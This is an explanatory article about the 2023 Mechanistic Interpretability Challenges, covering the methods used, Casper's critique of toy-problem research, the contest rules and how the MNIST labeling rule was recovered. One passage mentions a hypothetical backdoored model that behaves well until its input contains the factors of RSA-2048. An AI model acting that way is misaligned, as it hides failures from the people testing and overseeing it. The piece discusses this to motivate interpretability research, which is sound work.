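# The 2023 Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges: Recovering Hidden Labeling Rules from Trained Networks

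## Why the challenges were set, and the ideas needed to follow them

The Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges are two puzzles that Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published in February 2023. Each puzzle is a small trained neural network, and the task is to find the secret rule Casper used to label its training examples. One network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, and the other sorts pairs of whole numbers into two classes. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn (2023) recovered the picture rule in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*. They explained most of how the second network produces its labels in a companion post, but did not find its rule and argued that nobody could feasibly read it from the network.

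Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Casper defined it loosely as anything that helps to explain a model's internals or the algorithms they implement. The alternative is to treat the network as a black box and learn about it only from its inputs and outputs.

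### From an input to two scores

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the intermediate results for a given input. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

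Casper's image classifier is a convolutional network. Its input is a 28-by-28 grid of pixel brightnesses from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The output is large wherever the picture matches the pattern of weights. For example, a grid with positive weights down the middle column and negative weights on either side detects vertical strokes. Later layers combine these local responses. Near the end, a layer of 200 neurons holds everything the network has computed about the picture. A final matrix turns those 200 numbers into two scores, called logits, one for label 0 and one for label 1, and the network chooses the label with the higher logit.

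The second network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer. Its input is a sequence of three tokens: a number x, a number y (both from 0 to 112) and a fixed marker. The network outputs the label at the marker's position. The embedding is a lookup table that gives each token a list of 128 numbers. The network adds to this list a second one that depends on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every later part of the network adds its output.

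Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each of the eight attention heads gives the three positions weights that add up to one, forms the weighted average of their vectors, passes it through matrices of its own and adds the result to the stream. Since the third token never changes, the vector at its position is at first identical for every input, and everything about x and y arrives there through attention. Then comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP: 1,024 neurons that work on each position separately, with one matrix before the ReLU and one after it. Last, the unembedding matrix converts the finished vector into scores. Writing r for the residual stream at the third position, the whole computation is

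r₁ = r₀ + attention(x, y)

r₂ = r₁ + MLP(r₁)

scores = U · r₂

where U is the unembedding matrix.

### Looking inside

With only two possible labels, the network's choice depends only on the logit difference, which is the score for label 1 minus the score for label 0. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the label the same. The logit difference is useful because it splits into contributions from single neurons. Suppose the last layer has just two neurons, with activations 3 and 0.5. Their weights are −0.2 and 0.4 toward label 0, and 0.5 and 0.1 toward label 1. The scores are then −0.4 and 1.55, and the logit difference is 1.95, so the network outputs label 1. Subtracting the weights first gives the same answer and also shows how much each neuron contributes. The weight differences are 0.7 and −0.3, so the first neuron contributes 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and the second contributes 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15. The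 pair (0.7, −0.3) is the direction in the space of activations along which the logit difference increases fastest. In the image classifier, the same subtraction gives a list of 200 numbers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) helps researchers plot activations that have too many dimensions to view directly. Each picture produces 200 activations, which make it one point in a 200-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If the first two directions account for most of the spread, a two-dimensional plot loses little of it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the first two accounted for about 90 percent in the image classifier. But PCA ranks directions only by how much the activations vary along them, and a direction with little variation can still matter a great deal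 to the output, so ideas drawn from a PCA plot need further testing.

Feature visualization is a way to find out what a neuron responds to by building an input that strongly activates it. The researcher starts from some image, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. The result is an image, often a strange one, of a pattern the neuron responds to strongly. The procedure works for any direction in activation space, not only for single neurons.

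Ablation tests how much a part of the network contributes to a task. The researcher replaces that part's activity with an uninformative value and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the part was not doing much for this task. Zero can be a poor choice of value. If a neuron's activation is normally 5 and drops only when it detects something, setting it to zero sends a strong signal to the rest of the network. Researchers therefore also use the neuron's average, its minimum, or its activation on some other input. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied to both networks, swaps activations between inputs that are interchangeable under the proposed explanation.

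### Addition on a circle

Just before Casper set his puzzles, these methods had produced an unusually complete success. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs, and its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

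The mechanism they found is a kind of clock. Space the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, so that each number is an angle. To add b to a, start at a's angle and turn by b's; going past the top takes care of the remainder. In the network, the embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. Attention and the MLP then combine them by the identities from school trigonometry:

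cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the last matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer. With one value of w, the closest wrong candidate still scores about 0.998, so the network adds up the waves for five values of w. These waves peak together only at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

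Several measurements support this explanation. The embedding has appreciable strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make real use of five. A sum of the five predicted cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variation. The ablations are the most persuasive evidence, because the network improved when Nanda and colleagues removed what the explanation leaves out. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output scores reduced the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) by 70 percent, while removing any one of the five raised it sharply.

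The finding has held up, but the clock is one of several solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes periodic features, combined by the same identities, in an image-generating model that does modular addition on pictures.

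### The streetlight

Casper thought Nanda's evidence for the clock was thorough enough to leave little room for argument, but in early 2023 he objected to who had picked the problem.

Casper told Filan that explaining a network takes two steps. Someone has to come up with a hypothesis about the computation, then check it against the network. He thought the checking was going reasonably well, but that coming up with the hypothesis was about as hard as getting a machine to write a program from a specification or from examples, or to translate one programming language into another. Researchers had avoided this difficulty by working on "very, very simple problems where the hypotheses are easy". Modular addition is an example. Anyone who picks it already knows what a correct program has to compute, and a mathematician who sees sine waves in the weights will think of rotation fairly soon. Casper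 added that papers seldom reported how researchers had chosen the task. If researchers try several tasks and write up the one that gave a clean result, the published successes are little evidence of how well the methods would work on a problem someone else had chosen. There is also no reason to train a network on a task if a person can write a short program for it.

Casper called this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (June 2023), he warned that a field of cherry-picked and toy work might never produce methods that keep up with real-world AI. This worried him because he wanted a great deal from the field, including help with failures that are almost invisible from outside a model. In the interview he borrowed an example from the alignment researcher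 Paul Christiano: a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that factoring it would be a cryptographic feat. No amount of ordinary testing would trigger the failure, but someone who could read the model's internals might have a chance of finding it.

Filan questioned the difficulty of the first step, since a researcher who has the weights already knows, in some sense, exactly how the network works. Filan added that partial tools can be valuable even where full translation is hopeless, much as a type checker catches errors in a program without working out what the program does. Casper liked the comparison but knew of few examples. Filan also suggested that people learn from toy problems which kinds of structure help them understand a network. A commenter on Casper's June post also defended toy problems, arguing that they require few resources,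 are open to more people, and are good for trying out immature ideas.

These are decent defenses of small problems, but they don't answer the charge about selection. Researchers can study small problems and still let someone else choose them, which is more or less what Casper arranged with two puzzles he conceded were "completely toy". Two puzzles by one author are hardly a representative sample of problems, though. A solution shows that the methods can work on a problem chosen by someone else, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often they will.

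Casper and Nanda cooperated despite their disagreements. Casper gave feedback on Nanda's paper, and Nanda helped fund the prize for the challenges. They and Heimersheim later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025).

### Networks with a known program

A puzzle needs a known answer, but a trained network doesn't come with a description of the algorithm it learned. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) had just introduced a compiler that avoids this problem by building the network from a program written in advance. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that works on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention head.

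One of their examples computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP writes a 1 into the residual stream wherever the letter is "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages those values over all positions up to the current one. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one holds the MLP's 1 or 0, and one holds the answer. Because the network's mechanism is known, an interpretability method that gives a different explanation of it is wrong.

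The weakness is that compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which nothing in training encourages. Lindner and colleagues described the compiled networks as sparse, inefficient and not necessarily realistic, and tried to make them more like trained ones by using training to compress them into fewer dimensions.

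Casper wrote a labeling function, ran it over the data and trained a network on the resulting labels. This combined ordinary training with an answer key that only he had. A network compiled with Tracr contains its program by construction, but training on labels only pushes a network to agree with them, and it is disputed whether the network then contains anything like the program that produced them.

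## What was released, what was hidden and what counted as a solution

Casper trained each network on labels from his secret program, then published its weights with a few hints and waited for people to send him solutions. He disclosed much more about one puzzle than about the other.

| | Image challenge | Transformer challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Network's weights | public | public |
| Inputs | MNIST pictures, free to download | all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 |
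| Correct labels | secret | public for every pair |
| Program | secret, but describable in one sentence | secret |
| Ingredients of the program | the reference image | none |
| Training data | 50,000 pictures | half of the pairs |
| Accuracy Casper quoted | 95.58% on test pictures | 97.27% on the other half |

The image program splits MNIST roughly in half between the two labels. Casper's last hint was an image of a handwritten "1", and he said only that it might help. The program compares every input to this image.

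Casper reused much of Nanda's modular addition code for the transformer, which is why the number 113 also appears here. He described the inputs as integers from 0 to 113, but according to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 113 is the fixed third token, so the inputs run from 0 to 112 and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Casper's main hint was two pictures of the whole grid of pairs, one colored by the correct labels and the other by the network's labels. He pointed out that the network's mistakes all lie near the curved parts of the boundary between the two colors.

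### A secret function and a secret program

A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so two programs that always give the same answers compute the same function. In the image challenge, both the function and the program were secret. Only the program was secret in the transformer challenge, because a public picture showed the label, 0 or 1, for each of the 12,769 input pairs. A commenter asked Casper why the network mattered if the picture already showed the right labels. Casper replied that the goal was to use interpretability tools to find the program that explains the labels, not to find the labels themselves. He added that by a labeling "function" he had meant a labeling program.

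The image solvers could learn about the labels only through the network. They could run any picture through it, but it mislabeled about one test picture in 23, and they had no way to know which. They could therefore measure how often a proposed rule agreed with the network, but not how often it was correct. Casper's labeling program would agree with the network on only 95.58 percent of the test pictures, so a candidate that agreed on 99 percent would describe the network better than the program does but would get some of the program's labels wrong.

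Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's final rule agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of pictures. If, as a rough approximation, this figure and the network's 95.58 percent accuracy applied to the same pictures, the rule would differ from the network on 3.8 percent of them, and the network would be wrong on 4.4 percent. Because there are only two labels, the rule is right wherever it differs from a wrong network. It could therefore be wrong on as few as 0.6 percent of pictures, if all of its disagreements fall on the network's mistakes, or as many as 8.2 percent, if none do. Agreement alone can't show where in this range the rule falls. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sent a draft to Casper, who had the answer key and confirmed that they had found the right rule.

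In the transformer challenge, a candidate program is easy to check by running it on all 12,769 pairs and comparing the result with the picture. But passing doesn't show that the candidate is Casper's program, because infinitely many programs pass, including a table that lists every label. Casper presumably wanted something short, but he gave no hint about this program's length and said only that he had designed both rules not to be overly simple.

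The network's outputs also didn't help in finding the program, because they were just the published picture with some errors added. The network could help only through its internals, and only if training had left some trace of the program's structure there. Someone could just as well have ignored the network and tried to guess formulas from the picture. That would have meant writing a program from examples, which Casper considered hard in general, though here every example was supplied.

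### What a winner had to send

Each challenge offered a prize to the first person to send Casper the program and a justified mechanistic explanation of the network, for instance in a notebook of runnable code. He allowed any interpretability tool, including older ones such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Solvers could first work out the rule by non-mechanistic means and use it to find the mechanism, but they still had to supply the mechanism and enough evidence for it. Casper, and possibly Nanda, would make the final decision on whether a solution counted.

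Because of this permission, a winning entry is not by itself evidence that looking inside a network can produce the right hypothesis. Casper had argued that coming up with the hypothesis was the hard part, but his terms allowed solvers to do that without looking inside the network. The reference image made this easier than he intended, and he later regretted publishing it because one person found the image rule just by playing with the model.

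He set no threshold for how much evidence was enough. Acelas set stricter rules for three later transformer puzzles in *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Solvers submit either a labeling function or a file of weights, depending on the puzzle, and a website scores it automatically against a held-out test set. This removes the judge's discretion, but the score measures only whether the outputs are right, so a person who guessed the function without understanding the network would get the same score as one who had reverse-engineered it.

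The entry for the transformer explained the network in detail but didn't include the program. Casper acknowledged that this did not solve the challenge as he had posed it. He wrote that he could have refused the entry, since one of the main points of the exercise was to show how hard it is to recover a program. He accepted it because he found the explanation illuminating and thorough, with little reasonable room for improvement, and he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". In effect, he waived the half of his win condition that required the program. The award reflects his judgment that the explanation was good, so it shouldn't count as a second recovered rule.

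In February Casper offered prize money of $500 per challenge and Nanda $250, for a total of $1,500. At Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's request, Casper and Nanda donated that amount to AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people who wanted to work on AI safety. In June Casper gave Nanda's offer as $500 per challenge, which would make his own share $250. He may have swapped the two shares by mistake, or they may have changed the arrangement.

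### How accurate the transformer was

Casper quoted an accuracy of 97.27 percent for the transformer on the half of the pairs he had held out from training. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn measured 98.6 percent on all pairs. The figures are compatible if the network makes no mistakes on the half it trained on:

(100 + 97.27) / 2 ≈ 98.6

The two solvers added a note to the transformer part of *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* that Casper had indeed assumed perfect accuracy on the training half. They didn't know which pairs he had trained on, so they couldn't check this and always quoted accuracy over the full set.

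Casper's assumption that the networks were perfect on their training data was probably wrong. When a commenter asked about this in February, Casper replied that he didn't believe they were perfect. The same commenter measured the transformer's accuracy at 99.7 percent on the training pairs and 97.5 percent on the test pairs, which also averages 98.6 percent. Either way, the network mislabels between 170 and 180 of the 12,769 pairs. If Casper's assumption holds, all of these mistakes are in the held-out half, but by the commenter's figures about 160 are there and about 20 are among the training pairs.

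### Imperfect networks as test cases

Neither network reproduces its rule exactly. Casper expected people to object that if training never converged on the rule's behavior, a solver might be searching the weights for something that isn't there. He replied that the models engineers have to work with don't tend to learn simple, elegant programs like the clock in Nanda's network, and he wanted the puzzles to present the same difficulty.

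That is a good reason to study imperfect networks, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Casper asked for a program and for an explanation of the network, and these differ when the network is imperfect. His program and the transformer disagree on more than 170 pairs. A complete explanation of the transformer has to predict those mistakes, and his program predicts none of them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn said they didn't expect the original rule to improve their predictions of what the network would do.

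Imperfection also affects how to interpret a failure. Casper suggested that an approach unable to solve puzzles like these may not be very promising for AI safety. This is reasonable if the network contains the program, but if it approximates the labels in some other way, even a flawless interpretability method would not recover the program.

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to which of these situations a solver is in. The image classifier is the less accurate of Casper's two networks, but its rule is the one that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered, with help from the reference image. Even perfect accuracy would not have guaranteed success, because a network could reach it by memorizing every label.

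*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a 32-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers. It is right 98.5 percent of the time, almost the same as Casper's transformer. ARC's researchers analyzed its weights and built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time. An imperfect network can therefore contain enough of a method for people to extract and correct it. However, the researchers knew from the start what the network was supposed to compute, which is the information Casper withheld. They also made less progress with a 432-parameter network that is right 95.3 percent of the time on sequences of ten numbers, and they don't consider it fully explained.

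ARC also sets a different goal, which is to estimate the network's accuracy by deduction from its structure, not by running it on a sample of inputs. Explaining only an ideal version of the network would give the wrong estimate, so the solver also has to explain the network's mistakes.

In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023), Rick Goldstein examined the transformer's mistakes one row of the grid at a time, holding x fixed while y varies. The network makes no mistakes in rows that have the same label throughout, some in rows where the label changes once, and tends to make more where it changes twice. Its mistakes thus come from misplacing the cutoffs, the values of y at which the label changes. Goldstein suspected that further training, perhaps with smaller batches or on all of the pairs, would make the patterns behind these cutoffs smoother,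 but he hadn't tried it. The experiment would be worth doing because it could help show whether the network was moving toward something like Casper's inequalities or only fitting the picture more closely.

### From February to July 2023

The puzzles went unsolved for about three months. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on them at an Alignment Jam, a research hackathon run by Apart Research. The basic solution to each took them about 24 working hours, and Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on tests and the write-up. LessWrong's index of *Alignment Jam* posts dates the image solution to May 9 and the transformer solution to May 25. Casper had expected the puzzles to take longer to solve, and several other people who contacted him had got stuck.

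Both labeling rules were public by the time Casper published his retrospective in June. Goldstein's account of the transformer followed on July 28, according to LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page. It took him about a month of focused work on a research grant. He had Casper's program and quoted it in full, so he already knew the rule and was looking for the network's mechanism. The contest was over, but Casper offered to give another $500 to a charity of Goldstein's choice, and Goldstein picked StrongMinds, which treats depression.

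## How the image classifier's rule was recovered

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked backward from the image classifier's output. The network first puts each picture through two rounds of convolution, ReLU and pooling. Pooling shrinks the grid by replacing each small block of numbers with a single number. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* lists the next layer as a matrix that converts 400 numbers into the activations of 200 neurons. Another ReLU follows before the final matrix. The solvers concentrated on the 200 neurons because everything that affects the label passes through them.

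The solvers started from the direction in which the logit difference increases. The network also adds a constant, called a bias, to each score regardless of the image. The solvers could ignore the biases at this stage because these don't change the direction, though they help determine where along it the label flips.

### A V-shaped plot

Next, the solvers ran PCA on the 200 activations. When they plotted the first two directions, which hold most of the variation, the points lay along two lines that met in a V. The pictures that the network labeled 0 were at the corner, and those it labeled 1 were spread along the two arms.

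The first PCA direction gave a picture's position along the V, from the tip of the left arm, through the corner, to the tip of the right arm. The second gave its distance from the corner, so it roughly tracked the label. One would expect a V if the network measured a single quantity and gave label 1 to pictures at either extreme and label 0 to those in the middle. The plot showed that label 1 covers two separate groups, which a list of the network's labels would not have shown, but it did not show what the quantity was.

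The two PCA directions are at right angles, so they may not line up with the arms of a V. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore fitted a line to each arm, giving two new directions in the 200-dimensional space. They were more interested in these than in the PCA directions because each corresponded to a single group of label-1 pictures.

### The "1" and the "anti-1"

To find out what the directions meant, they tried feature visualization on the logit difference, then the two PCA directions, then the two arms. None of the resulting images was very clear. In hindsight, the logit difference was a poor target because two opposite patterns both increase it, but that doesn't explain why the images for the arms were also unclear.

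Visualizing single neurons worked better. The solvers did this for each of the 200 neurons and noticed two main types of image, one resembling a "1" and the other a "1" in negative. Only a few neurons contributed much to the PCA and arm directions, and these were the same ones the solvers had already picked out by eye. Neurons that pointed along the right arm had visualizations resembling a "1" with some stripes, while those for the left arm resembled its negative, which the solvers called an "anti-1".

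This gave them the idea that the network might be measuring how much a picture looks like a "1", so they added Casper's reference image, which is a "1", to the plot. It was the farthest point along the right arm. They then looked at the farthest picture along the left arm, a "0", but it didn't help. They went back to the visualizations and eventually tried a picture that isn't in MNIST, the reference image with light and dark reversed. It matched the direction of the left arm perfectly.

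The hint makes it hard to tell how much of this discovery came from the network's internals. The solvers had seen a handwritten "1" before they saw any "1"-shaped visualizations, and without it they might have been slower to recognize the striped shapes. Casper's hint did not include a negative, however, and they got that half of the idea from the neurons. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the image, and they probably would have reached the general idea. But their final formula uses the hint image itself as its template, and striped visualizations would have been a rougher substitute.

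### A score with two cutoffs

The solvers now knew what the two arms represented but still needed a precise criterion. They arrived at it by trial and error. Write x for the pixels of a picture and c for the pixels of the reference image. A simple way to measure how well the picture matches the "1" is to multiply each pixel of x by the corresponding pixel of c and add up the products. The same calculation with 1 − c measures how well it matches the anti-1. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

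Σxc − Σx(1 − c) = 2Σx(c − ½)

The factor of 2 makes no difference to the ranking of pictures, so the solvers used Σx(c − ½) as their score.

The solvers compared candidate scores in two ways. They drew a histogram of each score, colored by the network's labels, to see whether the colors separated cleanly, and they plotted the score against the first PCA direction to see how tightly the two were related. The histogram is closer to what Casper asked for, but it uses only one bit of information per picture. The PCA direction is continuous, so the solvers could tell whether a new candidate was an improvement even when few labels changed.

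Looking inside the network helps in practice because the first PCA direction separates pictures that strongly resemble the "1" from those that strongly resemble the anti-1. The logit difference is also continuous, but it is high at both ends of the V, so ranking pictures by it puts the two kinds together.

The final criterion was that a picture gets label 0 when

−17305 < Σx(c − ½) < −7762

and label 1 otherwise. The opening summary of *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* has a misprint here and gives class 0 in both cases. Pictures that clearly resemble either the "1" or the anti-1 get label 1, and only the pictures in between get label 0. About 17,000 pictures fall on the "1" side, 14,000 on the anti-1 side and 29,000 in the middle.

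This rule agrees with the network on 96.2 percent of pictures. Giving every picture the same label would agree on only about 50 percent, since the labels split roughly in half. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the network's own mistakes could plausibly account for the remaining disagreement, because its error rate is similar. But the two rates probably come from different pictures. Their three groups add up to 60,000 pictures, the size of MNIST's training set, while Casper measured accuracy on the separate test set. His 50,000 training pictures presumably come from those 60,000, and networks tend to make fewer mistakes on pictures they have trained on. If this one does, its mistakes explain less of the disagreement than one would expect from the similar rates.

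### Detectors for both ends

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the network's 200 neurons into three groups. They counted 48 "1" detectors, which become active for pictures on the "1" side, and 31 anti-1 detectors, which become active for pictures at the opposite end. They classed the other 121 as dead, meaning they have no useful effect on the label. The network outputs label 1 if either group of detectors is active enough, and label 0 otherwise. Interventions on the two groups later supported this division.

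Kola Ayonrinde, whom the solvers thank for the observation, noticed that every significant neuron pushes toward label 1. This surprised the solvers, because in a network with two labels one would normally expect some neurons to push toward each. They took it as a sign that label 0 might simply mean "everything else". For this to work, the biases and the neurons' activity when they detect nothing must together give label 0 the higher score.

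Some arithmetic explains why a network would settle on this arrangement. The solvers' cutoffs are large because their input pixels run from 0 to 255, while the reference image runs from 0 to 1. If both ran from 0 to 1, the score could never fall below −392, which is 784 pixels times −½. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe the stored values in the same way, with 0 for the background and 255 for full ink. Dividing the cutoffs by 255 puts them at about −67.9 and −30.4. The midpoint between them is −49.2, and each lies 18.7 away from it. With s for the rescaled score, the criterion for label 1 becomes

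|s + 49.2| > 18.7

A weighted sum of pixels followed by one cutoff can't implement this, because it can separate high scores from low scores but can't put both extremes on the same side. Two ReLUs can, since the absolute value of a number is ReLU of the number plus ReLU of its negative:

ReLU(s + 49.2) + ReLU(−s − 49.2) − 18.7 > 0

The first term is a "1" detector and the second is an anti-1 detector. Both are added, so they push toward label 1, while the constant at the end pushes toward label 0. As s increases, the second term falls to zero and then the first begins to rise, so a plot of one term against the other has two straight arms that meet at a corner.

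This formula idealizes Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's circuit and doesn't come from them. With direct access to the pixels, two neurons could compute their criterion exactly. Casper's network uses 79, which receive their input through two convolutional layers. The solvers' account largely starts at the 200 neurons. It explains what the detectors respond to and how they determine the label, but not how the convolutions and the 400-by-200 matrix build the detectors from small local patterns.

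### Why a distance gives the same rule

Casper's actual program has no anti-1. Casper explains that he used the L1 distance between each picture and the reference image, which is the sum of the differences between corresponding pixels, ignoring minus signs. Pictures at a small or large distance got label 1, and those at a medium distance got label 0.

Casper's rule divides the pictures in almost the same way as the solvers' rule, even though the solvers multiplied pixels and compared the picture with two templates, while Casper subtracted pixels and used one. The derivation that follows comes from neither Casper nor the solvers, and it needs only school algebra.

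Let every pixel run from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), and suppose that the reference image is purely black and white, so that each pixel of c is either 0 or 1. Where c is 0, the difference |x − c| is just x. Where c is 1, it is 1 − x. A single expression covers both cases:

|x − c| = c + x − 2xc

Adding this up over all the pixels gives

Σ|x − c| = Σc + Σx − 2Σxc = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½)

The last sum is the solvers' score, so the L1 distance equals a constant (the amount of ink in the reference image) minus twice the score. The distance falls as the score rises, so a band of medium scores corresponds to a band of medium distances.

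The score itself has a simple meaning. The factor c − ½ is +½ at every pixel on the reference image's stroke and −½ everywhere else. The score is thus half of the picture's ink that falls on the stroke minus half of the ink that falls off it. A 3-by-3 grid is enough to show how this works. Let the reference be a "1" that fills the middle column, so that Σc = 3:

| Picture | Ink on the stroke | Ink off the stroke | Score | L1 distance |
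|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A blank square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A "7" (top row and right column) | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | 6 |
| A "0" (every square except the center) | 2 | 6 | −2 | 7 |
| The reference in negative | 0 | 6 | −3 | 9 |

Each distance is 3 minus twice the score. No picture can score higher than the reference, because the reference has all the ink that raises the score and none that lowers it. For the opposite reason, no picture can score lower than the reference's negative. This explains why the solvers found the reference at the tip of one arm and why its negative was the right template for the other. But the algebra applies only to the rule. The training data contained no picture as dark as the negative, so Casper's network could have produced almost any output for it. The negative's match with the left arm was therefore evidence about the network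 itself.

MNIST digits contain some gray pixels. LeCun and colleagues explain that the original scans were purely black and white, and that the gray appeared when software resized them and smoothed the edges. Variance Explained's *Exploring handwritten digit classification* includes a histogram of 10,000 of the pictures, in which most pixels are blank, another group is at full ink and relatively few are in between. The derivation's expression for |x − c| is still exact if either of the two corresponding pixels is fully black or fully white. If both are gray, it overstates the difference by at most ½. This can happen only where soft edges in the two pictures overlap, so the solvers' rule and Casper's should differ mainly on pictures very close to a cutoff.

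### Which pictures fall on each side

With the rescaled cutoffs, the formula gives L1 distances of Σc + 60.9 and Σc + 135.7. These are estimates of Casper's cutoffs, since the solvers fitted theirs to the network's labels, and Casper describes the distances in his retrospective only as small, medium and large.

The constant Σc drops out if the rule is stated in terms of ink, with a fully inked pixel counting as one unit. A picture gets label 0 if its ink off the stroke minus its ink on the stroke is between 60.9 and 135.7, and label 1 otherwise. For scale, *MNIST mean and std* gives an average pixel value of 0.1307, which is about 102 units of ink per picture.

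To fall on the anti-1 side, an image only needs a lot of ink away from the stroke of the "1" and at least 135.7 units of ink in total, about a third more than average. It doesn't have to look like a dark square with a "1" cut out of it, which no handwritten digit does. This also explains the "0" that the solvers found at the far end of the left arm and couldn't interpret. *MNIST Digit Recognition* (2016) compares the average darkness of the ten digits and finds that "0" has the most ink and "1" the least. Variance Explained adds that a few pixels at the center, dark in a "1" and blank in a "0", would help a lot in distinguishing the two. A "0" drawn with a thick pen has a great deal of ink, nearly all of it away from the stroke of the "1", so it is about as far from the reference as a digit can get.

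The "1" side is also broader than its name suggests. A picture with less than 60.9 units of ink gets label 1 wherever the ink is, and by the same rule so does a blank page. A picture with an average amount of ink needs only about a fifth of it on the stroke to get label 1. Pen thickness alone can change the label. For example, a "0" with 5 units of ink on the stroke and 145 off it would have a difference of 140 and get label 1. The same "0" drawn with a thinner pen, with 3 units on the stroke and 97 off it, would have a difference of 94 and get label 0.

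So the rule doesn't sort pictures by digit, and someone who studied only which digits received which labels would have found a confusing pattern. The description "looks like a 1, looks like an anti-1, or neither" led the solvers to the right score, but the score is more accurately described as a measure of ink on and off one stroke.

The solvers' program also differs from Casper's, though it computes almost the same function. Casper accepted it as the right rule, which seems fair because, wherever the algebra is exact, no experiment on the labels could reveal whether Casper had subtracted pixels or multiplied them.

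### Reading the rule from weights alone

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed MNIST pictures for the PCA plot and the reference image for their formula. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, extracted the rule without using either, but from a different kind of network. Their network has a bilinear layer instead of a ReLU. This layer computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them together.

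The advantage of multiplication is that it keeps the whole layer within reach of ordinary linear algebra. For any chosen output, the layer's calculation can take the form

λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a pattern, called an eigenvector, and v · x measures how well the input matches it. The number λ sets how much a match counts, and its sign determines whether the match raises or lowers the output. The eigenvectors are computed directly from the network's weights, so a researcher can display each one as an image without running any pictures through the network.

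Pearce and colleagues applied this to the difference between the two output scores. One pattern had a large positive weight, and the rest had weights close to zero. The main pattern was positive where the target "1" has ink and negative elsewhere. Because the layer squares the match, a picture that fits either the positive or the negative region raises the output, but if it fits both, the two matches partly cancel. This one squared term thus serves the same function as Casper's two groups of detectors. Two smaller patterns seemed to reflect slight overfitting, and one appeared to penalize diagonal strokes.

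The rule happens to suit this kind of layer very well. The condition |s + 49.2| > 18.7 is the same as

(s + 49.2)² > 350

which is a single squared match with a constant added inside the square. It also fits with another of their findings, that biases helped a great deal on this task but not on their others. Without a bias, the network would have no direct way to add the 49.2. A rule with several unrelated conditions would presumably have left a less tidy set of patterns.

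They describe the rule as high cosine similarity to the target or to its negative, whereas Casper's rule uses L1 distance. The two rules are similar, but cosine similarity compares relative pixel values and ignores overall brightness. Halving every pixel value in a picture would therefore leave its cosine similarity unchanged but could move it across one of Casper's cutoffs.

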